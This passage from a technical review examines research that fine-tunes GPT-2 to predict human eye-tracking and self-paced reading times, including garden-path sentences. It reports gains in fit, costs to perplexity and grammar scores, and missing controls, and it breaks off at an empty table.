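Kiegeland and colleagues also used two eye-movement datasets besides the Dundee Corpus, Provo and ZuCo. *The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017) contains the eye movements of 84 students reading 55 short passages from online news, popular science magazines and fiction. It has many readers but only 2,689 words of text. ZuCo combines eye tracking with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes the first part, in which 12 people were recorded for four to six hours each. A second part added 18 participants. Kiegeland and colleagues used the parts of ZuCo in which people simply read sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia.

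| Corpus | Readers | Mean gaze duration | Words for training | Words for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 10 | 141 ms | 20,895 | 20,207 |
| Provo | 84 | 164 ms | 1,114 | 1,114 |
| ZuCo | 12 and 18 | 92 ms | 7,761 | 7,715 |

The main target was gaze duration, the total time a reader's eyes rest on a word before first moving to another, averaged over all readers. These averages are short given that a single fixation typically lasts 220 to 250 milliseconds, probably because a reader who skips a word counts as zero. If so, the target reflects how many people look at a word as well as how long they look. The team excluded from training any word that every reader had skipped.

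GPT-2 calculated surprisal from one sentence at a time, without the preceding sentences as context. This matches ZuCo, where, according to *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing*, participants saw a single sentence and pressed a button for the next. It fits the other two corpora less well, because people reading the Dundee articles or the Provo passages had already read the preceding sentences. A name that had already appeared in an article, for example, could be familiar to the reader but have high surprisal under GPT-2.

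The regression also ignores spillover, the delay a difficult word causes in reading the words after it. Kiegeland and colleagues call this a limitation but note that eye movements show less spillover than self-paced reading. Kennedy, Pynte and colleagues found little evidence of it in the Dundee data (*Frequency and predictability effects in the Dundee Corpus*). When Yoshida and colleagues later applied the method to self-paced reading of misleading sentences, they included the surprisal of the two preceding words.

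### The training runs

The team set aside 40% of each corpus for testing. From the remaining 60%, they drew 70% at random as training data and repeated this with three random seeds. They trained each model on one corpus and tested it on either the same corpus or a different one, which gave nine pairings for each size of GPT-2.

Every run lasted 5,000 steps of one sentence each, and the program updated the weights every two steps. GPT-2 therefore went through the Dundee training sentences about five times, the ZuCo sentences 11 times and the 56 or so Provo sentences almost 90 times. Each run took between 12 minutes and four hours of GPU time, which is little by current standards.

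Because each training step uses one sentence, the regression estimates its coefficients from about 20 words, and they vary a great deal from sentence to sentence. In some sentences b₁ will be negative by chance, which reverses the gradient, so training makes slowly read words more probable. These errors should partly cancel over thousands of steps, but they add noise.

Every 50 steps, the team recalculated surprisal on the test data and measured delta log-likelihood by cross-validation. They fitted the two regressions to four fifths of the test words, scored them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every word. Because they fitted new coefficients for each test corpus, differences in average reading speed between corpora do not affect the result, which depends only on how well the pattern of surprisals matches the pattern of reading times.

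### Gains in predicting reading times

The table shows delta log-likelihood in hundredths of a nat per word. The first number is the score before fine-tuning and the second is the best score during the run, averaged over the three seeds.

| Trained on → tested on | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee → Dundee | 0.78 → 1.11 (+43%) | 0.68 → 0.90 (+33%) | 0.63 → 0.98 (+55%) |
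| Provo → Dundee | 0.78 → 1.01 (+30%) | 0.68 → 0.84 (+24%) | 0.63 → 0.78 (+23%) |
| ZuCo → Dundee | 0.78 → 0.91 (+17%) | 0.68 → 0.75 (+11%) | 0.63 → 0.69 (+9%) |
| Dundee → Provo | 2.14 → 2.52 (+18%) | 2.04 → 2.14 (+5%) | 1.67 → 2.19 (+31%) |
| Provo → Provo | 2.14 → 2.67 (+25%) | 2.04 → 2.36 (+16%) | 1.67 → 2.43 (+45%) |
| ZuCo → Provo | 2.14 → 2.18 (+2%) | 2.04 → 2.18 (+6%) | 1.67 → 1.71 (+2%) |
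| Dundee → ZuCo | 1.41 → 1.75 (+25%) | 1.37 → 1.53 (+12%) | 1.17 → 1.59 (+37%) |
| Provo → ZuCo | 1.41 → 1.69 (+20%) | 1.37 → 1.45 (+6%) | 1.17 → 1.34 (+15%) |
| ZuCo → ZuCo | 1.41 → 2.26 (+61%) | 1.37 → 1.94 (+42%) | 1.17 → 2.12 (+81%) |

The average gain was about 45% when the training and test sentences came from the same corpus and 16% when they came from different ones. Much of what GPT-2 learned was therefore specific to one set of readers, one kind of text or one recording method. Still, training on about 1,100 words of Provo improved the predictions for Dundee by 23% to 30%, more than training on seven times as many words of ZuCo did. This may be because Provo's reading times are averages over 84 readers, which makes them less noisy.

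Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small had the best fit on all three corpora, in line with the reversal that Oh and Schuler found. After fine-tuning on the same corpus, GPT-2 large fit each one better than the original GPT-2 small did, but GPT-2 small still had the best fit when it was fine-tuned too. GPT-2 medium gained the least and had the worst fit after fine-tuning on all three corpora, so size alone does not determine the gain.

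The results on Provo are the least certain, because its test set has only 1,114 words and the scores vary a lot between runs. For GPT-2 large trained on Dundee, the gain on Provo was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.37. Kiegeland and colleagues report no consistent improvement on Provo for models trained on Dundee or ZuCo.

### The size of the gains

The 55% gain is relative to a small baseline. For GPT-2 large trained and tested on Dundee, the increase from 0.63 to 0.98 hundredths of a nat per word is 0.0035 nats. Over the 20,207 test words, this adds up to about 71 nats. Taken at face value, the measured reading times are more than 10³⁰ times as likely under the new regression as under the old one. For the same model trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo, the total gain is about 0.4 nats, which is negligible.

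The Dundee result is strong evidence of an improvement because it combines a tiny gain on each word with a large number of words. A different calculation shows how much better the predictions became. If the errors follow a bell curve, surprisal explains the following share of the variance that remains after length and frequency:

share explained = 1 − e^(−2ΔLL)

A score of 0.0063 nats corresponds to 1.25% of the remaining variance, and 0.0098 nats to 1.94%. Fine-tuning increased the explained share by about half but left more than 98% unexplained. Some of that is noise that no model could predict, especially in averages over only ten readers.

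The effect on the prediction error is similarly small. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example of a mean squared error of 4,000, which is a typical error of 63 milliseconds. If the Dundee predictions were off by that much, the improvement would reduce the error by about 0.2 milliseconds.

### The choice of the best step

The reported gains are somewhat inflated because the team selected the best of about 100 measurements on the test data itself. Even if training had no real effect, the score would fluctuate, and its highest value would usually be above the starting score. The highest value could never be below the starting score, which is one of the candidates. So the fact that all 27 results in the table are positive is not, by itself, evidence that training had an effect.

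A separate validation set would have avoided the problem. Each run left 18% of its training corpus unused, and the team could have used those sentences to decide when to stop training, then measured the gain once on the test data. But the best score typically came near the end of training. The fit was still improving late in those runs, so their best scores are unlikely to be just chance peaks.

### Random reading times

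A control experiment gives a rough idea of how large the bias is. The team replaced the reading times in the training data with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, then trained the model on these and tested it on real reading times. In most runs, prediction error rose and delta log-likelihood fell as training went on.

With random reading times, selecting the best step still produced apparent gains of between 0% and 9%, averaging 2.4% over the 27 combinations, compared with an average of 26% with real reading times. Most of the improvement must come from real information in the reading times. However, the smallest gains are indistinguishable from the control's. GPT-2 large trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo gained 2.1% with real times and 2.4% with random ones. The control may also underestimate the bias, because a score that falls during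 training has fewer chances to reach a high value than one that fluctuates around a plateau.

Random times are also unrelated to a word's length or frequency. The control therefore cannot show whether GPT-2 learned how context affects reading times or found a better way to express the effects of length and frequency. Researchers could separate these possibilities by swapping reading times between words of similar length and frequency, which would preserve those two effects but remove the effect of context.

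### How the coefficients change

The regression coefficients give some indication of what GPT-2 learned. During fine-tuning, the surprisal coefficient tended to rise and the length coefficient to fall. The unigram surprisal coefficient fell on Dundee and ZuCo but rose on Provo. These trends were clearest when the training and test data came from the same corpus. Kiegeland and colleagues conclude that surprisal became a more important predictor.

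A higher coefficient alone would be weak evidence for this, because the coefficient can also rise when all surprisals shrink by the same factor, which is the shortcut that Yoshida and colleagues had to block. The higher delta log-likelihood is better evidence because this shrinking does not affect it.

The falling coefficient of length suggests that surprisal now accounts for part of the effect of length, for example because fine-tuning made long words less probable in general. If the effect of length were linear, this would not improve the score, since the baseline regression already includes a linear term for length. But if the relationship is curved, fine-tuning could adjust GPT-2's surprisals to fit the curve more closely. The score would then improve even though GPT-2's predictions had not become more like a reader's.

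The same could happen with word frequency, which is hard to measure. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, which Kiegeland co-wrote, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) object to taking frequency from wordfreq but contextual surprisal from a language model. They estimated both from mGPT, a multilingual model, by sampling texts from it and averaging the probability it gave to each word along the way.

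Their example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". Subtracting a word's surprisal in this context from its unigram surprisal measures how much easier the context makes the word to predict. With frequencies from wordfreq, the results are almost equal, at 11.7 for "salt" and 11.5 for "coriander". With mGPT's own frequencies, they are 16.7 and 22.9, so the context helps much more with "coriander".

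Hopton and colleagues then compared the two kinds of frequency estimate on gaze durations in 11 languages. The difference between unigram and contextual surprisal predicted reading times significantly better when both surprisals came from mGPT. With either estimate, frequency was a stronger predictor than contextual surprisal. Kiegeland and colleagues took their frequencies from wordfreq in 2024, so part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from surprisals that compensate for inaccurate frequencies.

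### Other reading measures

The team also trained GPT-2 on total reading time and on the duration of the first fixation. The results for total reading time resembled those for gaze duration. GPT-2 large rose from 1.11 to 1.93 on Dundee after training on the same corpus, a gain of 73%, while several of the gains were below 2% when the model was trained on one corpus and tested on another.

Results for first fixations were more erratic. Before fine-tuning, surprisal predicted them very poorly, with scores below 0.1 on Dundee. After training on Dundee, GPT-2 small improved from 0.09 to 0.14, while GPT-2 large jumped from 0.08 to 1.21. The large model's score on Provo rose from 1.29 to 5.07, about twice the highest result for gaze duration. The standard errors were also large, at 0.47 and 1.77. Since only one of the three models improved this sharply, it seems more likely to have learned a shortcut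 than to have gradually moved closer to readers' expectations, but the team did not investigate the cause.

The Provo data would allow a more direct test of those expectations. Besides recording eye movements, Luke and Christianson asked 470 other people to guess the next word at each point in the passages, and collected about 40 guesses per word. If fine-tuning makes GPT-2's expectations more like people's, its probabilities should move closer to these guesses, which were not used in training.

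## What the reading-time training cost GPT-2

Kiegeland and colleagues checked whether fitting the models more closely to reading times had made them worse in other ways. They measured the fine-tuned models' perplexity, tested them on two language tasks and had them generate text. Almost every result was worse than before fine-tuning. Most of the declines look small, but the paper gives exact figures only for the generated text and shows the rest in charts.

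### Perplexity

The team measured perplexity on the same held-out sentences that supplied the test reading times, both before fine-tuning and at the step where the model predicted reading times best. Perplexity generally rose when the fit to reading times improved.

GPT-2 went through some of the Dundee sentences several times, but the objective never rewarded it for predicting their words. Ordinary fine-tuning on those sentences would normally make a model better at predicting the rest of the corpus, because it would learn the newspaper's vocabulary and style.

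When Yoshida and colleagues used a similar method, GPT-2 small's perplexity on the Natural Stories texts rose from 53 to 80, or about 0.6 extra bits of surprisal per token. They describe their losses as comparable to those in the earlier experiment.

The reading-time objective does not keep perplexity low. If training raised the surprisal of every word in a sentence by 1 bit, perplexity would double. But if b₁ is 3 milliseconds per bit, the regression could lower its constant b₀ by 3 milliseconds and predict the same reading times, so the reward would not change. The reward depends only on how surprisal differs from word to word, so average surprisal can drift.

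### Grammar and story endings

For the language tasks, the team used the version of each model that best predicted the test reading times. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, the fine-tuned models were generally slightly less accurate than the originals. These are overall scores, so they can't show whether the models got slightly worse on every rule or much worse on a few.

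The second task was LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a short narrative passage. People can do this easily after reading the whole passage, but not if they see only the final sentence. Fine-tuned models tended to do slightly worse here too. The training may have contributed directly, since it presented one sentence at a time and did nothing to maintain GPT-2's use of information from earlier sentences. The team did not test this explanation.

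Earlier studies had found that training on eye movements or brain recordings could improve a model's performance on language tasks. Kiegeland and colleagues looked for such a benefit and found none.

### The KL penalty

The results so far come from training without a KL penalty, the term that discourages a model from moving away from its original probabilities. The team also tried penalties of 5, 50 and 500. These are much larger than the ones used for chat assistants because the reward is a squared error in milliseconds, which can reach the thousands.

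In a rough calculation that assumes a mean squared error of 4,000, GPT-2 large's improvement on Dundee lowers the error by about 28. With a penalty of 500, an average divergence of 0.056 nats would cancel that gain, but with a penalty of 5 it would take 5.6 nats, so the model would be almost free to change.

Heavier penalties led to smaller rises in perplexity and smaller gains in predicting reading times. The table compares the gains in delta log-likelihood with no penalty and with a penalty of 500.

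| Trained on → tested on | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee → Dundee | 43% → 31% | 33% → 25% | 55% → 28% |
| Provo → Dundee | 30% → 19% | 24% → 6% | 23% → 13% |
| ZuCo → Dundee | 17% → 13% | 11% → 5% | 9% → 9% |
| Dundee → Provo | 18% → 10% | 5% → 7% | 31% → 25% |
| Provo → Provo | 25% → 11% | 16% → 10% | 45% → 19% |
| ZuCo → Provo | 2% → 3% | 6% → 7% | 2% → 11% |
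| Dundee → ZuCo | 25% → 20% | 12% → 10% | 37% → 17% |
| Provo → ZuCo | 20% → 25% | 6% → 11% | 15% → 16% |
| ZuCo → ZuCo | 61% → 41% | 42% → 30% | 81% → 35% |

The penalty reduced every gain for models trained and tested on the same corpus, from an average of 45% to 26%. For models trained on one corpus and tested on another, the average gain fell only from 16% to 13%, and in seven of the 18 cases the gain was larger with the penalty. All three model sizes gained more with the penalty when trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo, and vice versa. For GPT-2 large, the gain from ZuCo to Provo rose from 2% to 11%.

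This pattern suggests overfitting. Without a penalty, GPT-2 can fit its predictions to quirks of the training sentences and their readers, which helps on other sentences from the same source but not elsewhere. The penalty discourages such changes. It also made the runs steadier. For GPT-2 large trained on Dundee and tested on Provo, the standard error of the best score fell from 0.37 to 0.03 hundredths of a nat.

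Any single exception is weak evidence. For GPT-2 large, the penalty's advantage from ZuCo to Provo totals less than 2 nats over the 1,114 test words. The three model sizes were also tested on the same words, so their agreement is not three independent confirmations.

Even with a penalty of 500, BLiMP accuracy generally stayed below that of the original models, though the drop was smaller. The penalty therefore reduced the harm from the reading-time training, but it also reduced the gain.

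### Generated text

The team gave each model the first three words of 500 news articles and let it continue for up to 50 tokens. They calculated the percentage of distinct words in each continuation. A lower percentage means more repetition. The table shows the averages over three training runs, with standard errors, for models trained and tested on the same corpus.

| Model and corpus | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | After, penalty of 500 |
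|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Dundee | 82.5 | 81.1 ± 1.0 | 76.6 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-2 small, Provo | 82.5 | 72.2 ± 2.0 | 69.5 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-2 small, ZuCo | 82.5 | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 75.9 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, Dundee | 84.4 | 80.8 ± 0.4 | 83.2 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-2 medium, Provo | 84.4 | 67.5 ± 0.8 | 75.9 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, ZuCo | 84.4 | 85.0 ± 0.9 | 81.9 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-2 large, Dundee | 84.8 | 67.1 ± 14.7 | 82.4 ± 0.2 |
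| GPT-2 large, Provo | 84.8 | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 76.8 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 large, ZuCo | 84.8 | 84.6 ± 1.9 | 81.1 ± 0.2 |

GPT-2 large trained on Dundee had the largest and least typical drop, from 84.8% to 67.1%. The standard error was 14.7 points, so the three runs differed widely. Two runs at about 82% and one at about 38% would produce these figures, so a single run may have collapsed into repetition while the others lost little.

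The drops after training on Provo are more reliable, because all three model sizes lost between 10 and 17 points and the results varied little between runs. Training also repeated Provo's few training sentences far more often than those of the other corpora. Training on ZuCo barely affected the variety of the two larger models' text.

The penalty made the text more varied in four of the nine cases and more repetitive in the other five, including all three for GPT-2 small. This is possibly because the penalty applies to the contexts in the training sentences, while a model generating text soon reaches contexts unlike any of them. The effect of a small change in the probabilities it gives to words can then build up, because each word it writes becomes part of the context for the next.

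Kiegeland and colleagues also measured how evenly the generated text spread its information. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, people prefer to avoid sharp peaks and dips in surprisal. The team computed surprisals with a separate small model, the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, and calculated their variance within each continuation. Without a penalty, the variance rose in all nine cases, so the text became less even. With a penalty of 500, it fell in eight of the nine.

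The models that changed most produced less even text after fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the team's suggestion that training on reading times might make a model's text more even. Repetition could explain some of the more even text, since Pythia can easily predict words that have already appeared. For GPT-2 small trained on Provo with the penalty, the average surprisal of the text was 18% lower than before fine-tuning.

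### Why perplexity should rise

Some rise in perplexity is expected whenever a model that predicts text well moves towards different expectations. A model's average surprisal on a text is the sum of two quantities:

average surprisal = H(text) + KL(text ‖ model)

The first is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the writing is. No model can reduce it. The second is the KL divergence from the words' real probabilities to the model's, which is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

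Suppose that in some context one word follows 90% of the time and another follows the remaining 10%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average surprisal of

−0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

All of this is entropy, and the perplexity is e^0.325, or 1.38. Now suppose that readers give the first word a probability of only 0.7, and fine-tuning makes the model agree with them. The average becomes

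−0.9 · ln 0.7 − 0.1 · ln 0.3 = 0.441 nats

The perplexity is now 1.55. The extra 0.116 nats are the divergence between the text and the reader. A better training method could not avoid this increase, because any model that matched the reader would have it.

But GPT-2 does not match the text perfectly, so moving its probabilities towards readers' could also lower its perplexity. If it had started by giving the first word a probability of 0.6, moving to 0.7 would have lowered its average surprisal from 0.551 to 0.441 nats. By this argument, perplexity should rise only where GPT-2's probabilities are closer to the text than readers' are, which is probably true for many rare names.

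The same equation helps explain the effect of the KL penalty. The penalty measures divergence from the original GPT-2 rather than from the text, but the two divergences would be equal if the original GPT-2 matched the text exactly. The more closely the original GPT-2 matches the text, the more directly the penalty limits the rise in perplexity.

### Why task scores need not fall

The argument from entropy does not show how performance on downstream tasks changes, because a model's probabilities can become less accurate while its first choice stays the same. In the example, the first word is still more probable than the second after its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

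Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, changed GPT-2's probabilities in this way without any training. A language model computes a score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more equal without changing their order. A temperature of about 2.6 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0.3.

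With the best temperature, between 2.5 and 3.25 depending on the model and corpus, GPT-2's delta log-likelihood improved by 23% to 43% on Dundee and by 60% to 89% on Natural Stories. These temperatures left the model's top choice unchanged in every context but made its probabilities much less accurate. For GPT-2 small on Dundee, the average gap between the probability the model gave its top choice and how often that choice was right grew from less than 2 percentage points to almost 29.

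These gains on Dundee are of the same order as those from fine-tuning, although the two studies used different regressions. Fine-tuning may therefore have worked partly by making GPT-2 less confident. But lower confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because higher temperatures make generated text more varied and the fine-tuned models mostly wrote more repetitive text. Liu and colleagues found that most of their improvement came from words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. That improvement may reflect how the surprisals of word pieces add up as much as it reflects readers' expectations.

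The lower LAMBADA scores mean that fine-tuning changed some of GPT-2's top predictions as well as its confidence. The BLiMP scores are harder to interpret, because a sentence's total probability combines the probabilities of many words, and a change of temperature alone could reverse a close comparison between two sentences.

Becoming more like people probably did not cause either decline. People do better than GPT-2 on BLiMP and find LAMBADA easy, so a model that became more human-like in these respects would improve. Reading times mostly reflect fast, automatic processing, so a model could fit them better without gaining the knowledge that people use in deliberate judgements. But it would not have to lose its own knowledge of grammar either, which suggests that some of the loss was unnecessary.

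### The missing controls

Kiegeland and colleagues conclude that fitting a model's predictions more closely to reading times makes it worse at predicting text. They compared the same models before and after training, so the training clearly raised perplexity, but it is less clear that the human reading times caused the increase.

Almost any change to the probabilities of a model that already predicts text well can make its predictions worse. In the example with a true probability of 0.9, lowering the model's probability from 0.9 to 0.85 increases its average surprisal from 0.325 to 0.336 nats, and raising the probability to 0.95 instead increases it to 0.346. Training towards a meaningless target could therefore raise perplexity too.

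The team trained GPT-2 on random reading times but reported only how well it then predicted real reading times, not its perplexity. If perplexity had risen as much in those runs as in the runs on real times, the increase would have come from the training procedure rather than the human data. A fair comparison would also need to match how far the models' weights had moved from the original GPT-2, because random times push the weights in inconsistent directions and might change them less overall.

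A second useful control, which the team did not run, would be ordinary next-word training on the same sentences for the same number of steps. This would show how much of the damage comes from repeating a small set of sentences many times, which can make a model worse on new text whatever the training objective.

Comparing different KL penalties cannot replace these controls. A penalty restrains every change in the model's predictions, whether the change improves the fit to reading times, damages the model or does both. A stronger penalty would therefore shrink gains and losses together even if they came from separate changes. Training can also damage the model without improving its fit to ordinary reading. When Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reading times for one type of sentence, perplexity rose and the fit to ordinary reading mostly got worse.

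The closest experiment to the second control is in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* by Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), though they were testing whether models fit reading times poorly because the models had already seen the texts in training. They trained three models, with 28 million to 162 million parameters, on about 21 billion tokens that shared almost no long phrases with five reading corpora. They then fine-tuned the models on the texts of those corpora, including Dundee and Provo, using ordinary next-word prediction.

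After five and ten passes through the texts, both perplexity and the fit to reading times had fallen, most of all in the largest model. This supports a causal link in the other direction, since making the texts more predictable to the models made their surprisal less human-like. But Oh and colleagues tested the models on the same texts they had trained them on, which the human readers had not memorized, so the result does not show what ordinary fine-tuning would do to perplexity or fit on new sentences.

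Next-word training can also improve the fit to reading times when it gives a model experience similar to the reader's. In *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) studied German students of biology and physics who read textbook passages from both subjects. They adapted a language model to each group by training it on text from that group's subject, without using reading times. Models matched to the reader predicted go-past and total reading times better than a model that was highly accurate on the text, but they did not have the same advantage for first-pass times.

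The comparison fits the argument from entropy. When a physics student reads about biology, a model trained on physics should predict the text less well than one trained on biology, but it may better match what the student expects. The comparison also means that a control with ordinary fine-tuning could reproduce some of the gain in GPT-2's fit to reading times, as well as some of the decline in its performance.

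GPT-2 is small and old, so the losses measured on it may not carry over to current models. Newer models predict rare words and names much better than GPT-2, so training them to match a reader's expectations should raise their perplexity more, but the effect on their task scores can't be inferred from that. All the reading data was in English, and Kiegeland and colleagues list testing other languages as future work.

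## Training GPT-2 on sentences that mislead readers

Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ordinary writing, such as newspaper articles and film reviews. Yoshida and colleagues applied a version of the method to sentences that psychologists had written to mislead readers. GPT-2 learned to predict most of the extra time people spend reading these sentences, but its perplexity rose, by half or more for some model sizes.

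### Garden-path sentences

Most people who read "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" first imagine a girl giving food to a lamb, and then cannot make sense of the word "remained". In the correct reading, somebody served the girl lamb, and she stayed calm. "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm" avoids the problem. Psychologists call the misleading version a garden-path sentence. The garden-path effect is how much longer readers spend on "remained" and the next few words in the misleading version than in the clear one.

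Surprisal theory attributes this delay to readers not expecting "remained", which is improbable because few sentences that begin with "The girl fed the lamb" have the structure it requires. The main rival explanation is reanalysis, in which readers have dropped the correct structure, or never considered it, and need time to construct it. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) offers a third account, attributing the delay to changes in the reader's beliefs about sentence structure, independent of the particular words.

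Surprisal theory predicts that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in every sentence. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, measured this rate on ordinary sentences and applied it to garden-path sentences. In their example, an earlier study found a 70-millisecond delay. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the critical word would need 17.5 more bits of surprisal in the misleading version, which makes it about 185,000 times less probable. The models they tested predicted a much smaller delay than people showed.

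*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, people took 202 milliseconds longer on the word after "remained". GPT-2 small predicted a delay of 7 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction is probably not enough to explain how people process such sentences. They also acknowledged that people may rely on prediction but predict different words than GPT-2 does.

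People might differ from GPT-2 in how many interpretations of a sentence they can track at once. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with a model that builds explicit sentence structures, limiting it to between one and 1,000 structures at a time. Tighter limits generally produced larger predicted delays, but these were still far smaller than people's. Even with every structure compatible with the correct reading removed, the model assigned the critical word too high a probability to match the human delays.

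Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly on the human delays, without starting from a theory of what makes readers different. They wanted to find out whether a neural language model could reproduce the delays through surprisal and still work as a language model.

### The loss function

Training minimized a loss with two terms:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (measured timeᵢ − predicted timeᵢ)² + λ ‖β − β_start‖²

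The first term is the average squared error in predicting reading times. As in the original method, a linear regression predicts these times from surprisal, word frequency and word length. The regression here also includes the word's position in the sentence and the values for the two preceding words.

Kiegeland and colleagues fitted the regression coefficients, β, to all the words in a batch. The main change Yoshida and colleagues made was to leave out the critical region, which consists of the word that reveals the misreading and the two words after it. They then used the coefficients to predict reading times for all the words, including those in the critical region. This builds the assumption of a constant rate per bit into the training.

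The second term penalizes any change in the coefficients from their values before fine-tuning. Yoshida and colleagues added it to block the shortcut that GPT-2 had learned in preliminary runs.

### The shortcut through the coefficients

In those runs, training lowered GPT-2's surprisal on the words outside the critical region. This raised the milliseconds per bit, and therefore the predicted delay, without making "remained" less probable.

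The shortcut costs nothing on the ordinary words. If training multiplies their surprisals by s, a number below 1, the regression divides the original coefficient b by s, and the predictions stay the same:

(b/s) · (s · surprisal) = b · surprisal

For a critical word, only the coefficient has changed, so the predicted delay grows by a factor of 1/s. This shortcut is not possible in the original method, which uses the same words to fit the coefficients and calculate the error.

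This is a clear example of proxy failure. Yoshida and colleagues wanted certain words to be as unexpected for GPT-2 as they seem to be for readers, and used the error in milliseconds as a proxy. Gradient descent follows whatever change reduces the error fastest, and the easiest change was to make the other words more predictable. With so few training sentences, GPT-2 might have done this partly by memorizing the sentences.

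Testing on new sentences would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Memorizing the training sentences would not raise the predicted delays on new ones, but a general reduction in the surprisal of ordinary words would. The team fitted new coefficients for the test, using the fine-tuned model's surprisals on ordinary sentences from the same experiment, so shrinking the scale of those surprisals would have inflated the predicted delays there too. Delta log-likelihood would not have revealed the problem either, because a change of scale does not affect it. The clearest sign would have been a rise in the coefficients.

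The penalty discourages the shortcut but does not rule it out. The team set λ to 100. Suppose the rate starts at 2 milliseconds per bit. Raising it to 20 would add 100 × 18², or 32,400, to the loss. Completely missing a 200-millisecond delay on one word in a pair of 12-word sentences adds only 200²/24, or about 1,700, so the tenfold rise would increase the total loss even if it eliminated that error. A small rise can still reduce the total loss. If training has already brought the predicted delay to 100 milliseconds, raising the rate from 2 to 3 would bring it to 150, which would cut the error by about 310 and add a penalty of only 100.

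### Results on new sentences

The training data came from Huang and colleagues, who had written 24 sentence pairs for each of three types of garden path. One of the other two types resembles "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", where adding "that" after "found" removes the ambiguity. The other resembles "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", where adding a comma after "attacked" removes it. Between 220 and 440 people had read each sentence, and Yoshida and colleagues used the average reading time for each word.

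They discarded one set because of data errors and ran 23 rounds of training and testing. In each round they held out one pair of each type and trained GPT-2 for 500 steps on the others, which totaled about 1,645 words on average. They also removed any training pair that shared an ambiguous verb or a critical word with the test pairs.

The table shows what percentage of the human delay GPT-2 small predicted on the word after the critical one. The last column comes from separate runs in which the model trained on only one type of sentence.

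| Sentence type | Before training | Trained on all three types | Trained on this type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained ..." | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| "The girl found the lamb remained ..." | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained ..." | 15% | 73% | 54% |

Training on all three types also corrected the model's ranking of their difficulty. People slow down most on the "fed" sentences, but the original model predicted the longest delay for the "attacked" sentences. GPT-2 small gave the best results of the three model sizes, both before and after training.

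According to Timkey and colleagues, the original GPT-2 gives the critical region about 4 more bits of surprisal in the misleading "fed" sentences than in the clear ones. If the rate per bit stayed the same, a tenfold increase in the predicted delay would require a difference of about 40 bits, making the region about a trillion times less probable in the misleading sentences. Otherwise, the rate must also have risen, despite the penalty. Yoshida and colleagues report the predicted delays but not the surprisals and coefficients behind them, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

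Training on one sentence structure also raised the delays GPT-2 predicted for others. After training only on "fed" sentences, GPT-2 small predicted a delay of 51.5 milliseconds on "found" sentences, up from 9.6, and 48.9 milliseconds on "attacked" sentences, up from 18.1. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths. But the two predictions are nearly equal, while the percentages in the table imply human delays of about 50 and 120 milliseconds. The model may have learned that a verb in an unexpected place is very improbable, without learning which cases readers find harder.

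The fine-tuned models also predicted ordinary reading better than the originals, for all three sizes of GPT-2 and on all three collections of self-paced reading times tested. The garden paths may not be responsible, because most of the words in the training sentences lie outside the critical region. The first term of the loss includes the reading times of those words too, so part of the training closely resembled the original method. Training on the clear versions alone would show how much the misleading ones added.

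### A delay that surprisal should not explain

If this method could make GPT-2 reproduce any delay, we would learn little about expectation from its success with garden paths. Yoshida and colleagues therefore tried it on a delay that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Surprisal theory predicts the opposite, because a reader who has already seen "the senator" has good reason to expect a verb. The usual explanation is that the reader has to connect the verb with "the reporter", which is further back in the first version.

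For this test, the team left the surprisals of the preceding words out of the regression. Otherwise, the regression could have attributed the delay at the verb to a late effect of the less expected words "the senator".

The original models predicted slightly faster reading at the verb. After training on these relative clauses, they correctly predicted slower reading, but even the best, GPT-2 large, predicted only 22% of the human delay. Most models also became worse at predicting ordinary reading times. The method evidently cannot fit every pattern equally well, at least with 24 pairs of sentences. The comparison with the garden-path models is uneven, though, because those models had three types of sentence to learn from and could use the surprisal of preceding words. Yoshida and colleagues leave open whether more varied training data would remove the limit.

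### Perplexity and grammar

The table gives perplexity on the Natural Stories texts and accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP for both kinds of training.

| Model | Perplexity: original | Garden paths | Relative clauses | BLiMP: original | Garden paths | Relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
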